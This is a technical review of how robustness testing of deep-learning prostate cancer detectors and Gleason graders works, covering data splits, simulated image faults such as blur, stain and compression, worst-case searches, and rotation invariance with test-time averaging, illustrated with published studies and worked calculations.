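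A classifier that labels single patches avoids this problem because Gleason pattern 4 is defined the same way in both specimen types, but any threshold applied to its patch counts has to match the type of specimen. For the same reasons, the grader that Arvaniti and colleagues trained on tissue microarray spots would need a separate test on needle cores.

When a dataset includes both biopsy and surgical slides, a patient's biopsy and his removed prostate must be on the same side of the training-test split. The surgical grade also should not serve as the reference for the biopsy, because the needle can miss the worst tissue, and a classifier that grades the biopsy correctly would then be marked wrong.

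### Which split answers which question

The right way to split the data depends on the claim a developer wants to make. A laboratory that plans to install a grader built elsewhere needs tests on new hospitals and scanners. Patient-level splits at the developer's own hospital cannot replace these tests.

| What the tester keeps out of training | Question the test answers | What can still mislead |
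|---|---|---|
| Random patches | Can the classifier label the rest of a slide it has partly seen? | Shared slide, patient, stain and scanner |
| Whole slides | Does it work on another core from a man in the training set? | The man's other cores |
| Whole patients | Does it work on a new man at the same hospital? | The hospital's stain, scanner and grading habits |
| Whole hospitals | Does it work at a new hospital? | A scanner model that the training hospitals also use |
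| All slides from one scanner model | Does it work on a new scanner? | Differences in patients and staining between the laboratories |
| Nothing further: unseen slides scanned on two machines | Does the grade depend on the scanner alone? | Both grades can agree and be wrong |
| All biopsies, or all surgical specimens | Does it transfer to the other kind of specimen? | Different grading rules behind the labels |

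## Testing with blur, staining changes, dirt and other image faults

Slides from a new hospital contain only the faults that its laboratory happened to produce, and some damaging faults may be too rare for testers to measure their effect. Testers therefore also add faults to clean patches by computer and count how many predictions change. The tissue stays the same and only the image changes, as when a laboratory scans a slide twice.

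### Building a graded test

*Assessing and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models with Corruption Emulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 21 image faults for testing classifiers and traces them to their physical causes. A damaged blade tears the tissue or leaves fine lines across it, and a loose one cuts bands of uneven thickness. A section that doesn't lie flat can fold over or trap bubbles. Leftover wax keeps the tissue from staining evenly. The scanner adds more faults when its focus, exposure or lamp colour is wrong.

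The tester simulates each fault at several levels of severity. To simulate a stain that is too strong or too weak, Huang and colleagues separated the two dyes in the image, as stain normalisation does, and multiplied the amount of one or both. To simulate poor focus, they calculated how a misfocused lens would spread each point of light. Many testers use a simpler method, Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Averaging over a wider window of pixels, called the kernel, gives a stronger blur.

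Huang and colleagues asked senior pathologists to confirm that their five severity levels could occur in practice. A laboratory also needs to know at which levels pathologists can still read the images. It could show several pathologists the altered images in shuffled order and ask them to grade or reject each one. If a classifier's output changes on images they can still read, the classifier is at fault. If it changes only on images they would reject, the laboratory needs a quality check that catches those images before the classifier grades them.

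Tests need to count missed cancers and false alarms separately, because a pathologist will normally look at a region that the software has marked as cancer but may never look again at a tumour patch that it has labelled benign. A test of a Gleason grader also needs separate counts of patches that move to a higher pattern and patches that move to a lower one.

### The 2021 prostate stress test

*Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest published example of this kind of testing on prostate tissue. The tested model is an InceptionResNetV2 convolutional network that co-author Yuri Tolkach had earlier trained with other colleagues on about 1.5 million patches. In that earlier work, it was more than 98% accurate on outside slides. The network sorts patches about 150 micrometres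 wide into tumour, benign glandular tissue, and benign tissue without glands, such as muscle and fat, so it detects cancer but does not assign Gleason patterns.

They built six datasets from four institutions. Three came from the same 51 slides, scanned on three machines. Each dataset held 120,000 patches: 50,000 tumour, 50,000 benign glandular and 20,000 benign without glands. The network had classified every patch correctly beforehand, so the F1 score for tumour started at 1.0. They then applied twelve disturbances, one at a time, to every patch.

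| Disturbance | Effect on the detector |
|---|---|
| Flips | F1 above 0.98 |
| Random rotation | F1 above 0.976 |
| Greasy fingerprint (a fat droplet pasted on) | F1 below 0.98 |
| Elastic distortion, five grid sizes | F1 from 0.959 to 0.980 |
| Synthetic thread, with blur around it | F1 down to 0.92 |
| JPEG compression | Slight fall from quality 75, F1 above 0.95 down to quality 15, then a sudden drop |
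| Blur, 16 levels | 372 of 50,000 tumour patches missed at level 1 and 2,476 at level 2, with steady losses after that |
| Brightness | Losses from the smallest change, 10% |
| Contrast | Losses from the smallest change, 10% |
| Dark spots, one to three per patch | Losses grew with the number of spots and were worst for the largest kind |
| Stray squamous (skin-like) cells | Small loss from one cluster, growing with each one added |
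| Staining, nine other colour schemes | Substantial losses with schemes that looked poor |

F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of tumour patches found, FP the false alarms and FN the misses, so it can be used to estimate the number of wrong patches. With 50,000 tumour patches, a score of 0.976 corresponds to roughly 2,400 wrong patches, whether they are false alarms or misses. Random rotation therefore changed at most about 2% of the 120,000 patches. A score of 0.92 corresponds to between 7,400 and 8,700 wrong patches, depending on the mix of false alarms and misses.

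On this scale, slight blur does as much damage as rotation. At the second blur level, which pathologists would still have tolerated, the detector missed 4.95% of the tumour patches. The first level used a kernel one pixel wide, which averages each pixel only with itself and so should leave the image unchanged. The 372 misses at that level may come from another step, such as re-saving the patch, or from a wider kernel than the paper states. Anyone repeating the test should first run the whole procedure with the disturbance set to zero to see whether any predictions change.

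Scanners commonly save images at JPEG quality 80, and the detector's performance dropped little until quality fell far below that. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues still advise against going under 80, because people cannot see the difference across a wide range of settings and so would not notice if compression caused an error.

Raising the brightness or contrast reduced accuracy far more on one dataset than on the others. The researchers found that the operator of that dataset's scanner had adjusted it by eye instead of keeping the manufacturer's calibration. These tests can therefore reveal a badly calibrated scanner as well as a fragile network.

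### Which patches went wrong

Overall, the faults caused slightly more missed cancers than false alarms, but compression and fingerprints caused about equal numbers of each. Elastic distortion caused the most false alarms, probably because it changes the shape of glands, whereas most other faults hide detail that the network uses. Nearly all false alarms came from benign glandular tissue. The network almost never misclassified benign tissue without glands as cancer, with an error rate below 0.08% in all but the most extreme compression test.

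Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues also examined the errors at the fourth level of blur. Most of the missed tumour patches contained either a single cancerous gland or less, or well-formed cancer of Gleason score 3+3, which resembles normal tissue. The false alarms came from inflamed tissue, debris inside glands, shrinkage gaps around glands, and precancerous changes.

The choice of benign tissue affects the false-alarm rate. Some disturbances caused up to four times as many false alarms on the three datasets made from the same 51 slides as on two others, because the benign patches in those three came from beside tumours and often contained precancerous glands. A test set of entirely healthy cores would make a detector look safer than it is. Testing on training slides has a similar effect, because the network held up better under every disturbance on the dataset drawn from its own training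 patches than on the rest.

### The effect of starting from correct answers

The network had classified every patch correctly before the images were disturbed, so its score could not rise, and the test could not show whether a disturbance would correct some errors.

Suppose a classifier is right on 9,500 of 10,000 patches, and blur turns 300 right answers into wrong ones and 100 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, while the flip rate is 4%. Testing only the 9,500 correct patches would give a loss of 3.2%, which matches neither figure. It would also leave out 500 patches that probably include many borderline cases, where a small change in the image most easily changes the answer.

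The design makes results across six datasets and twelve disturbances directly comparable. But an F1 of 0.976 in this test is not comparable to the same score on ordinary patches. To estimate performance in routine use, a tester should sample patches regardless of the first prediction and report changes in both directions.

### From lost patches to a changed core

Missing 5% of tumour patches would rarely hide a large tumour. If 40 patches in a core contain cancer, the network would still detect about 38. Small tumours are easier to miss. Suppose a cancer covers three patches and the software reports it only if at least two are positive. At a 5% miss rate, with independent errors, the chance of missing the cancer is 0.7%. But the network disproportionately missed blurred patches with little tumour or well-formed glands. If the miss rate for such patches were 30%, the chance of missing the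 cancer would be 22%.

Missed cancer can also raise a grade. Some systems discard the patches that look benign and then grade the rest. If a core has 52 patches of pattern 3 and 48 of pattern 4, and slight blur makes the detector discard five of the pattern 3 patches, the core moves from grade group 2 to 3.

False alarms also add up across a biopsy. A fault that makes the classifier label 0.5% of benign glandular patches as cancer causes an average of one false alarm in a core with 200 such patches, and 12 in a set of 12 such cores. Whether these change the diagnosis depends on the software's threshold.

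### Searching for the worst setting

Testing only a few fixed settings may miss the one that causes the most errors. *REET* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2022) presents a free toolbox that searches for the most damaging setting. The user supplies a trained model, labelled patches and a limit on the size of each disturbance. For each patch, the software then looks for the setting within that limit that most increases the model's error. The toolbox covers changes in staining, focus, compression, brightness, resolution and geometry, as well as direct changes to pixels.

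When a disturbance changes the output smoothly, REET uses the model's gradients to find the direction that raises the error fastest. Otherwise it tries random settings and keeps the worst, which needs no access to the model's internals. It reports a fooling rate, in effect the flip rate under the worst setting found. In Foote and colleagues' example, a tumour detector was very sensitive to stain changes. Training it on images disturbed in the same way substantially lowered its fooling rates and slightly improved its accuracy.

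Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, used the toolbox to test twelve pathology foundation models and two ordinary convolutional networks against eleven disturbances. One of their four datasets was PANDA. They summed up each model's results by testing it at evenly spaced severity levels and averaging the AUROC:

PPI = (1/L) Σ AUROC(τ_l)

where L is the number of levels and τ_l is the severity at level l, scaled from 0 to 1. An average of this kind hides the shape of the decline. A model with AUROCs of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 at five levels scores 0.806. So does one with 0.86, 0.84, 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74. A laboratory with only mild faults would want the first model, and one with frequent severe faults the second. The tester should therefore ask for the whole curve.

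Pixel noise, brightness changes and JPEG compression lowered scores the most, to about 0.4 to 0.6. Scores were 0.6 to 0.75 with stain changes and 0.8 to 1.0 with blur, rotation, cropping and zoom. The foundation models were generally more robust than the convolutional networks, but the gains from larger models levelled off beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters (a network's adjustable numbers).

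These results differ from the 2021 ones, in which the detector tolerated heavy compression but did worse with slight blur. The search probably explains part of the difference. Random damage that wiped out all information would leave an AUROC of 0.5, so an average below that means the settings it chose pushed patches towards the wrong answer, which an ordinary scanner fault doesn't do. The networks also differ. The score depends on how severe the tester allows each disturbance to become, so changing those limits can even change the ranking of faults.

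The PANDA part of the test was also easier than grading. Yajnik and colleagues kept only biopsies that were benign or had one pattern throughout (3+3, 4+4 or 5+5), took patches filled mostly with that tissue, and asked the models to separate cancer from benign. Neither experiment measured how often blur or a stain change shifts a model's prediction from pattern 3 to pattern 4.

### Training for blur

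A developer can also train on faulty images, but a network trained on heavy blur may do badly on sharp slides. Xiang, Liu and Rantalainen (2025) showed this in *A mixture of experts (MoE) model to improve AI-based computational pathology*, using 916 breast cancers of grade 1 or 3. On sharp images, a convolutional network had an AUROC of 0.887 when trained on sharp images and 0.610 when trained on strongly blurred ones.

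They therefore trained several versions for different degrees of blur. The software measured each patch's sharpness by how abruptly brightness changed between neighbouring pixels, then used the version trained for that level of blur. When every patch was moderately blurred, this raised the AUROC of an attention-based convolutional system from 0.702 to 0.868. A system built on the foundation model UNI had a smaller gain, from 0.928 to 0.950. On the 100 most blurred real slides, the method separated the grades better than the standard UNI system but was slightly worse at predicting one of three tumour markers.

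UNI's advantage may not extend to very small images. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026) found that foundation models were no more resistant to blur than small networks when classifying single cells in colorectal cancer. Xiang's figures are also weak evidence of how much blur a prostate grader can tolerate, because separating breast cancers at the two ends of the scale is easier than separating neighbouring Gleason patterns.

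Another safeguard is to send patches to a pathologist when the network is uncertain. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues suggest that measuring this uncertainty could help to identify faulty images. But when Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested nine faults on pathology images in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, errors roughly doubled and the networks' confidence became unreliable. A developer who relies on this safeguard should show how many of the errors caused by image faults it catches.

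### Simulated faults and real ones

Simulated blur can differ from real blur in ways that people barely notice. Kohlberger, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Whole-Slide Image Focus Quality*, trained a network to find out-of-focus areas using sharp patches blurred by computer. Early versions classified almost all patches with real blur as sharp. Artificial blur smooths away camera sensor noise and JPEG compression artifacts, which remain in real out-of-focus scans, and the network had apparently learned to detect that smoothness.

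They corrected this by adding sensor noise and compression after the blur, and by using a disc-shaped kernel, which resembles lens blur better than a Gaussian one. The network's ranking of patches then agreed closely with a pathologist's focus grades on prostate and lymph node slides, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.94 on two scanners (1 would mean identical order). A robustness test that uses plain Gaussian blur, as the 2021 prostate test did, has the same weakness and could make a classifier look better or worse than it would on real scans.

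Simulations also tend to leave out the steps before classification. In the 2021 test, the faults other than staining changes were apparently added after stain normalisation, so the test could not show whether a thread or poor focus would disrupt the normalisation. It also left out tissue folds because they were too difficult to generate. Huang and colleagues simulated folds by adding up the optical densities where tissue overlaps, but they did so in colon slides.

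The step that separates tissue from glass can also fail. In *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms*, Boman, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025) compared two methods for this step, using the same prostate grader after each. One method applied a threshold to how sharply the image changes from point to point, and the other used a neural network. In the results table for 27,272 test slides, the threshold method found no tissue on 138 slides and the network found none on 24. The abstract gives 116 and 22, which leaves out some of the slides that each method missed. One Polish hospital supplied 87 of the 138 slides, which was 3.6% of the slides from that hospital, so an average across hospitals can hide a serious local problem.

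On slides where both tissue-detection methods found some tissue, the grader's overall agreement with pathologists did not differ significantly between the methods. However, the choice of method changed the grade group on 120 of 3,459 malignant slides (3.5%). Boman and colleagues note that a pathologist would probably not notice the cause unless the system showed which tissue it had analysed. The 3.5% leaves out the worst failures, because the comparison excluded slides where either method found no tissue.

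Simulating an image fault can show its effect on a classifier, but not how often the fault occurs. *Impact of Whole Slide Image Blurriness on the Robustness of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared 8,000 slides from two organs and two scanners, and found no significant link between the share of blurry patches and wrong predictions by four models. Typical blur may therefore matter less than the 2021 results suggest. But because most of the slides were sharp, the overall result can't rule out errors on the few badly blurred ones.

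Some evidence from prostate biopsies suggests that other cores compensate for such errors. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* (2023), at least some of the cores that the software missed had poor cutting, poor staining or mechanical damage, but the software detected every patient's cancer in other cores. The grade could still be wrong, because the missed core could contain the highest Gleason pattern.

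Testers can create realistic faults instead of waiting for them to occur. Kohlberger and colleagues scanned one lymph node slide 21 times, moving the focus by 0.4 micrometres each time. A laboratory could do the same with prostate cores near a grade boundary to get real blur of known severity on unchanged tissue. For dirt and threads, *Improving Quality Control of Whole Slide Images by Explicit Artifact Augmentation* (2024) describes how to cut real artefacts out of slides and blend them into clean ones.

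Measuring false alarms requires images of benign tissue with real faults. The evaluation of *GrandQC* (2024), a quality-control program, used 105 such regions from lung slides and 33 from colorectal slides, and counted how many the cancer software marked as tumour with and without the quality check. A similar test for prostate cancer would need benign cores with crushed edges, folds and poor focus, because these faults are the most likely to make normal glands look fused or poorly formed.

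## Why rotating a patch changes its predicted class

Turning a patch by 90 degrees removes no information from the image, unlike blur, dirt or compression. The tissue's angle depends on how the technician happened to lay it on the glass. A pathologist would give a core the same grade at any angle, but a network might not. In the 2021 stress test, random rotation changed the prostate detector's answer on at most about 2% of patches. Testers can find such errors without a reference grade, as they can when comparing two scans of the same slide.

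### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be a patch, g a rotation and g·x the rotated patch. A classifier f is invariant to the rotation if

f(g·x) = f(x)

A Gleason classifier should have this property, because pattern 4 is still pattern 4 on an upside-down slide. Equivariance is more general. A network layer Φ is equivariant if rotating its input changes its output in a matching, predictable way:

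Φ(g·x) = g′·Φ(x)

Here g′ is the change to the output that corresponds to g. Software that outlines the tumour in a patch should be equivariant, because the outline should turn with the tissue. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, treat invariance as the special case in which g′ leaves the output unchanged.

A network's inner layers should not be invariant to rotation, because a layer that discards orientation cannot detect whether features are in the right arrangement. A well-formed pattern 3 gland is a ring of cells around an opening, so the direction of its edge changes around the ring. If an early layer recorded only that edges were present, later layers could not distinguish a closed ring from scattered fragments. The network therefore needs to preserve orientation until its last layers and discard it only there.

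### Convolution follows shifts but not rotations

A three-by-three convolutional filter can detect a vertical edge if each of its rows is −1, 0, 1. At every pixel, it subtracts the total brightness of the three pixels on the left from that of the three on the right. Suppose a patch is dark (0) in its left half and bright (1) in its right half.

| Image | Filter response beside the edge |
|---|---|
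| Dark left, bright right | 3 |
| The same image moved one pixel to the right | 3, one pixel further right |
| The image after a quarter turn | 0 |
| The image after a half turn | −3 |

The filter is equivariant to shifts, meaning that its response shifts with the image, but it is not equivariant to rotation. A quarter turn produces zeros instead of the horizontal line of 3s that equivariance would require, because the pixels to the left and right of any point on a horizontal edge are equally bright. After a half turn the response is −3, and many networks replace negative responses with zero, so the edge disappears in that case too.

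Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter rotated the opposite way, then rotating the output. An edge detector therefore works at every quarter turn only if the network also has rotated copies of the filter. Some networks have exact copies built in. An ordinary network can learn copies from examples, but training doesn't guarantee that they are exact, and small mismatches pass through dozens of layers and shift the final scores.

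Vision transformers have the same weakness for a different reason. The network converts each 16 by 16 pixel colour tile into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies each number by a weight specific to its position in the tile. Rotating the tile pairs almost every number with a different weight. The network also adds a code for each tile's place in the patch, so a gland that moves from the top left to the top right gets a different code. It can learn to ignore these differences only through training.

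### Eight views that lose nothing

A square patch can be rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and mirrored at each angle, giving eight views. In a patch of 224 by 224 pixels, a clockwise quarter turn moves the pixel in row r and column c to row c and column 225 − r. Every pixel keeps its value, so any change in the prediction comes from orientation alone. The mirrored views are equally valid, because a scanner would record one if the technician had mounted the section the other way up.

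The tester should turn the patch in memory instead of saving it again as a JPEG, because a second compression would alter the pixels.

Rotating a patch tests only the network's response to orientation. If a technician rescans the slide at another angle, the software cuts the tissue along a new grid, so each patch also contains slightly different tissue. Rescanning therefore measures the combined effect of the new orientation and the changed patch content.

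### Angles in between

When a patch is rotated by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees, the new pixel positions fall between the old ones. The software has to estimate each new pixel from its neighbours, which blurs the image slightly. The corners cause a bigger problem, because a square turned by 45 degrees within its own frame covers only 83% of that frame, and the software usually fills the rest with black.

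Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2023) show in *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification* that the black corners left by rotation can change a patch's embedding. They rotated colorectal tissue patches and tracked the embeddings from Lunit-DINO, a transformer pretrained on pathology images. Quarter turns and flips barely moved the embeddings, but random angles moved them erratically. Suspecting the black corners, they enlarged each patch 1.5 times and kept only the centre, which leaves no empty corner at any angle. Lunit-DINO's embeddings then stayed in place. The embeddings of a similar transformer trained on everyday photographs still moved a lot, so orientation itself affected that network.

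A tester with access to the whole slide can avoid black corners by cutting a larger square, at least 317 pixels wide, rotating it and keeping the central 224 × 224 pixels. At 45 degrees, however, about 17% of the tissue in the patch is new, and if a fused gland enters at a corner, a change from pattern 3 to pattern 4 may be correct. To keep the tissue the same, the tester can black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the patch, in both the original and the rotated views. The circle contains 79% of the patch. To measure the effect of interpolation alone, the tester can rotate the circle by 45 degrees and back. This restores the original orientation, so any change in the prediction comes from the smoothing that interpolation causes.

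Without these controls, results at odd angles are hard to interpret. *Equi-ViT* (2026) reports that a standard vision transformer averaged 83.1% accuracy on pathology images across the test angles, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Some of that spread could come from corners and smoothing. In *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020), Lafarge, Bekkers and colleagues turned images, including some of prostate tissue, in steps of 22.5 degrees and found that an ordinary convolutional network outlined cell nuclei very inconsistently. Even a network they built to follow quarter turns varied at the angles in between.

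### Running the test

As in a blur test, the tester should sample patches regardless of the classifier's first prediction. The tester then runs the classifier on all eight views of each patch and saves the predicted class and the raw score for every class.

Suppose a classifier compares Gleason patterns 3 and 4, and the tester subtracts the pattern 4 score from the pattern 3 score. A positive difference means the classifier predicts pattern 3. For one patch, the eight views, starting with the original orientation, give differences of 0.5, 0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.6 and 0.4. The classifier predicts pattern 3 for six views and pattern 4 for two. The average difference is 0.25, so averaging the views still gives pattern 3.

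Whether this patch counts as unstable depends on the measure.

| Measure | Definition over a test set | Result for this patch |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate for one view | Share of patches whose class in that view differs from the original | A flip in the third and sixth views only |
| Flip rate for any view | Share of patches with at least one differing view | A flip |
| Agreement with the average | Share of patches whose original class matches the class of the eight-view average | Agreement |
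| Distance from the decision boundary | How far the embedding is from the point where the two scores tie | Proportional to the score difference, 0.5 |

If the technician had laid the slide so that the third view was the original, the original's score would have been −0.2 and the classifier would have predicted pattern 4. The average would still be 0.25, so the patch would count as a disagreement. A "rotation flip rate" is hard to compare with others if it is unclear which of these measures was used.

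For a single-layer classifier on an embedding z, the distance from the boundary between classes i and j is

m = [(w_i − w_j)·z + (b_i − b_j)] / ‖w_i − w_j‖

where w and b are the weights and constants that the classifier learned for each class. The top of the fraction is the score difference. Dividing by the length of the weight difference makes the distance independent of scale, because a classifier can double all its scores by doubling its weights without becoming any more stable. If the weight difference has length 2, the patch in the example is 0.25 from the boundary.

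The tester should also count changes from pattern 3 to 4 separately from changes in the other direction. If the starting orientations are arbitrary, a change from one view to another is as likely as its reverse, so the two counts should be roughly equal, which need not be true for blur. A clear imbalance suggests that the classifier is tuned to one orientation, perhaps because the laboratory that supplied the training slides always laid its cores in the same direction.

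### How far the embeddings move

In *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, Elphick, Yang and Turajlic (2024) tested twelve pathology foundation models. They rotated patches of kidney cancer in steps of 15 degrees and compared each rotated patch's embedding with the original's.

The first measure was cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It ranged from 0.016 to 0.145 across the models, or angles of about 10 to 31 degrees. The second was the share of a patch's nearest neighbours that stayed the same after rotation, which ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. A classifier that labels patches by their nearest neighbours, such as the one Ebbert and Della Corte used on prostate slides, could be sensitive to these changes.

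Training on rotated images made the models more invariant to rotation. Elphick and colleagues conclude that transformers need such training because nothing in their design makes them ignore rotation. All the models did worst at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, where the most corner area is missing, so part of the measured movement probably came from the missing corners. The study did not test whether the movement changed any patch's predicted class.

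### Why some patches flip

Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, tested the predictions themselves. They compared nine pathology foundation models with six general-purpose networks trained on everyday images, keeping each model fixed and training a single-layer classifier on its embeddings. They used only the eight lossless views, so corners and interpolation could not affect the results.

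The four patch collections covered 31 tissue classes from several organs, nine colorectal tissue types (with and without stain normalisation), and two kinds of colorectal polyp. None involved Gleason patterns. The table shows how often the single-view prediction matched the eight-view average prediction, and how many percentage points averaging added to balanced accuracy.

| Patches | Agreement, pathology models | Agreement, general models | Gain, pathology models | Gain, general models |
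|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 tissue classes | 95.6% | 83.0% | 0.50 | 1.98 |
| Colorectal, normalised stain | 98.7% | 96.2% | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Colorectal, original stain | 97.2% | 93.1% | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Two kinds of polyp | 96.5% | 92.7% | 0.11 | 1.56 |
| Mean | 97.0% | 91.2% | 0.30 | 1.28 |

The 97.0% measures agreement with the average over the eight views, so a patch can count as agreeing even when some of its views change class, as two did in the worked example. If the starting orientation is arbitrary, 3% disagreement could mean that anywhere from 3% to 24% of patches have at least one view that differs from the average. The share would be 24% if each of these patches had only one such view.

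Chen and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between a patch's eight embeddings, one per view, was almost the same for the pathology models (0.953) and the general ones (0.942). Greater similarity between embeddings therefore does not seem to explain the gap between the two groups. The similarity was 0.999 for a network designed to be equivariant, so the measure can detect invariance.

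They then checked which quantities could identify the patches whose class changed under averaging. Distance from the decision boundary identified them with an AUROC of 0.95, while the similarity of a patch's eight embeddings scored only 0.57, barely better than guessing. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions or more, and most movements run alongside the boundary or are too short to reach it. A movement of 1 unit never changes the class of a patch 2 units from the boundary, but a movement of 0.2 units can change the class of a patch 0.1 units away.

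A related measure divides the patch's distance from the boundary by the spread of its eight views in the direction that crosses the boundary. A ratio below 1 means the views are likely to fall on both sides of the boundary. On the 31 tissue classes, the ratio was below 1 for 9.9% of patches with pathology models and 33.9% with general ones. The patch in the worked example has a starting difference of 0.5 and a spread of 0.27, so its ratio is about 1.9, yet two of its views cross the boundary. The ratio only estimates the risk of a flip, so a value above 1 does not rule one out.

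Chen and colleagues conclude that pathology models' predictions flip less often because these models separate the classes more widely, and that their embeddings are no more invariant than those of general models. Wölflein and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since quarter turns barely moved the embeddings of Lunit-DINO, a pathology model, while they did move those of a transformer trained on photographs. But they also found that Lunit-DINO spread different patches further apart. A movement of the same size is less likely to change the predicted class when the classes are further apart, so the two findings may partly describe the same advantage on different scales.

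Yajnik and colleagues attributed their pathology models' tolerance of rotation to strong spatial invariance. Their test supports a weaker claim, because its prostate patches were clear examples of cancer or benign tissue. Such patches are probably far from the decision boundary, so a classifier can label them correctly at every angle even if its embeddings change with rotation.

Distance from the decision boundary matters more for Gleason patterns, because pathologists disagree about where pattern 3 ends and pattern 4 begins. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Improving Gleason Scoring* (Nagpal, Foote and colleagues, 2018) used labels from three pathologists for regions on 79 slides of surgically removed prostates. The network's scores shifted gradually from pattern 3 to pattern 4 as more of the pathologists chose pattern 4. Regions that pathologists disagree about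 therefore tend to be close to the network's boundary, where a rotation is most likely to change the predicted class. The flip rate between patterns 3 and 4 is probably higher than the 3% average that Chen and colleagues found on other tissue, but neither they nor Yajnik and colleagues measured it.

### What rotation averaging gains

Rotation averaging runs the classifier on all eight views and averages the scores:

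F(x) = (1/8) Σ_g f(g·x)

Averaging a classifier's predictions over eight views of a patch (four right-angle rotations, each with and without mirroring) makes the result exactly invariant to those rotations and reflections, whatever the network. Turning or mirroring the patch in any of these ways only reorders the views, so the average stays the same. A 45-degree rotation produces a new set of images, so the average can change.

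Nagpal and colleagues built this step into their Gleason grader. They combined the probabilities from the eight views with a geometric mean (the eighth root of their product), then did the same across four separately trained networks. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities always picks the same class as averaging the raw scores, which was Chen and colleagues' default method.

A majority vote is less effective than averaging because it ignores how strongly each view favours its class. Suppose five views favour pattern 3 by 0.1 and three favour pattern 4 by 0.4. Pattern 3 wins the vote five to three, but on average the views favour pattern 4 by 0.09. In Chen and colleagues' tests, voting lost about 30% of the gain from averaging.

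Averaging improved balanced accuracy in 50 of the 60 combinations of model and dataset, and overall it corrected 1.6 predictions for each one it made wrong. For pathology models on the polyp task, that ratio was only 1.06, and the gain of 0.11 points could be due to chance. This task is the closest of the four to separating Gleason patterns 3 and 4 because the polyps are hard to tell apart. Averaging may therefore make a Gleason grader more consistent but little more accurate.

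Averaging also takes eight runs per patch. Four views gave most of the gain: the original, its horizontal flip, its vertical flip and both flips together. Another way to save runs is to average only when the classifier is uncertain after the first view. Chen and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all classes are equally likely. With two classes, a cut-off of 0.25 corresponds to a top probability of about 96%, so the patch in the worked example, at 62%, would need averaging.

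With that cut-off, pathology models averaged predictions for 21% of the patches on the 31 tissue classes and gained 0.43 of the full 0.50 points in accuracy. This saves 69% of the computation, not the 79% the paper reports. The 79% is the share of patches that skip averaging, but the other 21% still need eight runs each, so the average is about 2.5 runs per patch.

Selective averaging does not guarantee exact rotation invariance, however. The classifier could confidently label a patch pattern 3 in one orientation, so that averaging is skipped, but be uncertain in another orientation, where averaging gives pattern 4. A laboratory that wants the same result for every orientation should average all patches, or at least measure how often the label changes.

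Chen and colleagues recommend skipping rotation averaging by default for pathology models, because stain matters much more. Without stain normalisation, the models' balanced accuracy on colorectal tissue fell by 7.2 points, whereas averaging recovered only 0.3 points. They acknowledge a weakness in their comparison of pathology models with general-purpose networks. The gain from averaging fell from 1.28 to 0.80 points when they retrained the general-purpose networks fully instead of training only a classifier on top, so part of the gap between the two groups may reflect how much each model had adapted to the task.

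### Whole slides

The small gains on patches disappeared when Chen and colleagues graded whole slides. They trained attention-based systems and added rotation averaging only during testing. On lymph node slides, averaging changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 across six models.

On prostate biopsies from PANDA, the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.901 with averaging and 0.905 without. This is from a single foundation model, UNI, and three rounds of cross-validation, and the paper gives no margin of error for the difference. Averaging did help UNI locate the cancer in the same biopsies. The overlap between the area it marked as cancer and the pathologists' annotations improved on 59% of 3,721 cancerous slides, by 0.66 points on average. That task separated cancer from everything else, so it did not test whether UNI could tell Gleason patterns apart.

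Pooling explains why the grade hardly changed. The slide's embedding is a weighted average of its patch embeddings, so if a rotation moves them in unrelated directions, the movements mostly cancel. With n equally weighted patches, the slide's embedding moves about 1/√n as far as a typical patch's, which is about 1/22 as far for 500 patches.

Chen and colleagues found that averaging would change the class of about 0.1% of patches, or one patch on a biopsy slide with 1,000. These patches were in the top tenth by attention weight, so the system did not ignore them, but there were too few to affect the result.

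Kappa can stay stable while the grades of individual cores change. If averaging corrects the grades of five cores in a hundred and makes five others wrong by the same amounts, kappa barely changes, even though ten cores have new grades. The PANDA comparison does not report how many biopsies changed grade group.

### When a few patches decide the grade

Flips in opposite directions largely cancel out in graders that depend on the proportions of each pattern. *Automated Gleason Scoring and Tumor Quantification in Prostate Core Needle Biopsy Images* describes a 2019 biopsy grader that determines the Gleason score from each pattern's share of the combined patch map. The second stage of Nagpal and colleagues' grader uses the percentages of the three patterns and the amount of tumour, and they describe it as fairly robust to errors in single regions. In a core with 60 patches of pattern 3 and 40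 of pattern 4, rotation would have to move 11 more patches up than down to make pattern 4 the majority, which is very unlikely if flips in the two directions roughly balance.

Nagpal and colleagues, however, graded surgical specimens. On a biopsy, any amount of a higher pattern counts, and a core that is entirely pattern 3 has no pattern 4 patches that could flip the other way and cancel the error. If a quarter turn moved only 0.5% of pattern 3 patches to pattern 4, independently, a core of 100 such patches would still have a 39% chance of at least one flip. If a higher grade group required at least five pattern 4 patches, the chance of one would be about 0.02%, or more if flips cluster in cores with several borderline glands.

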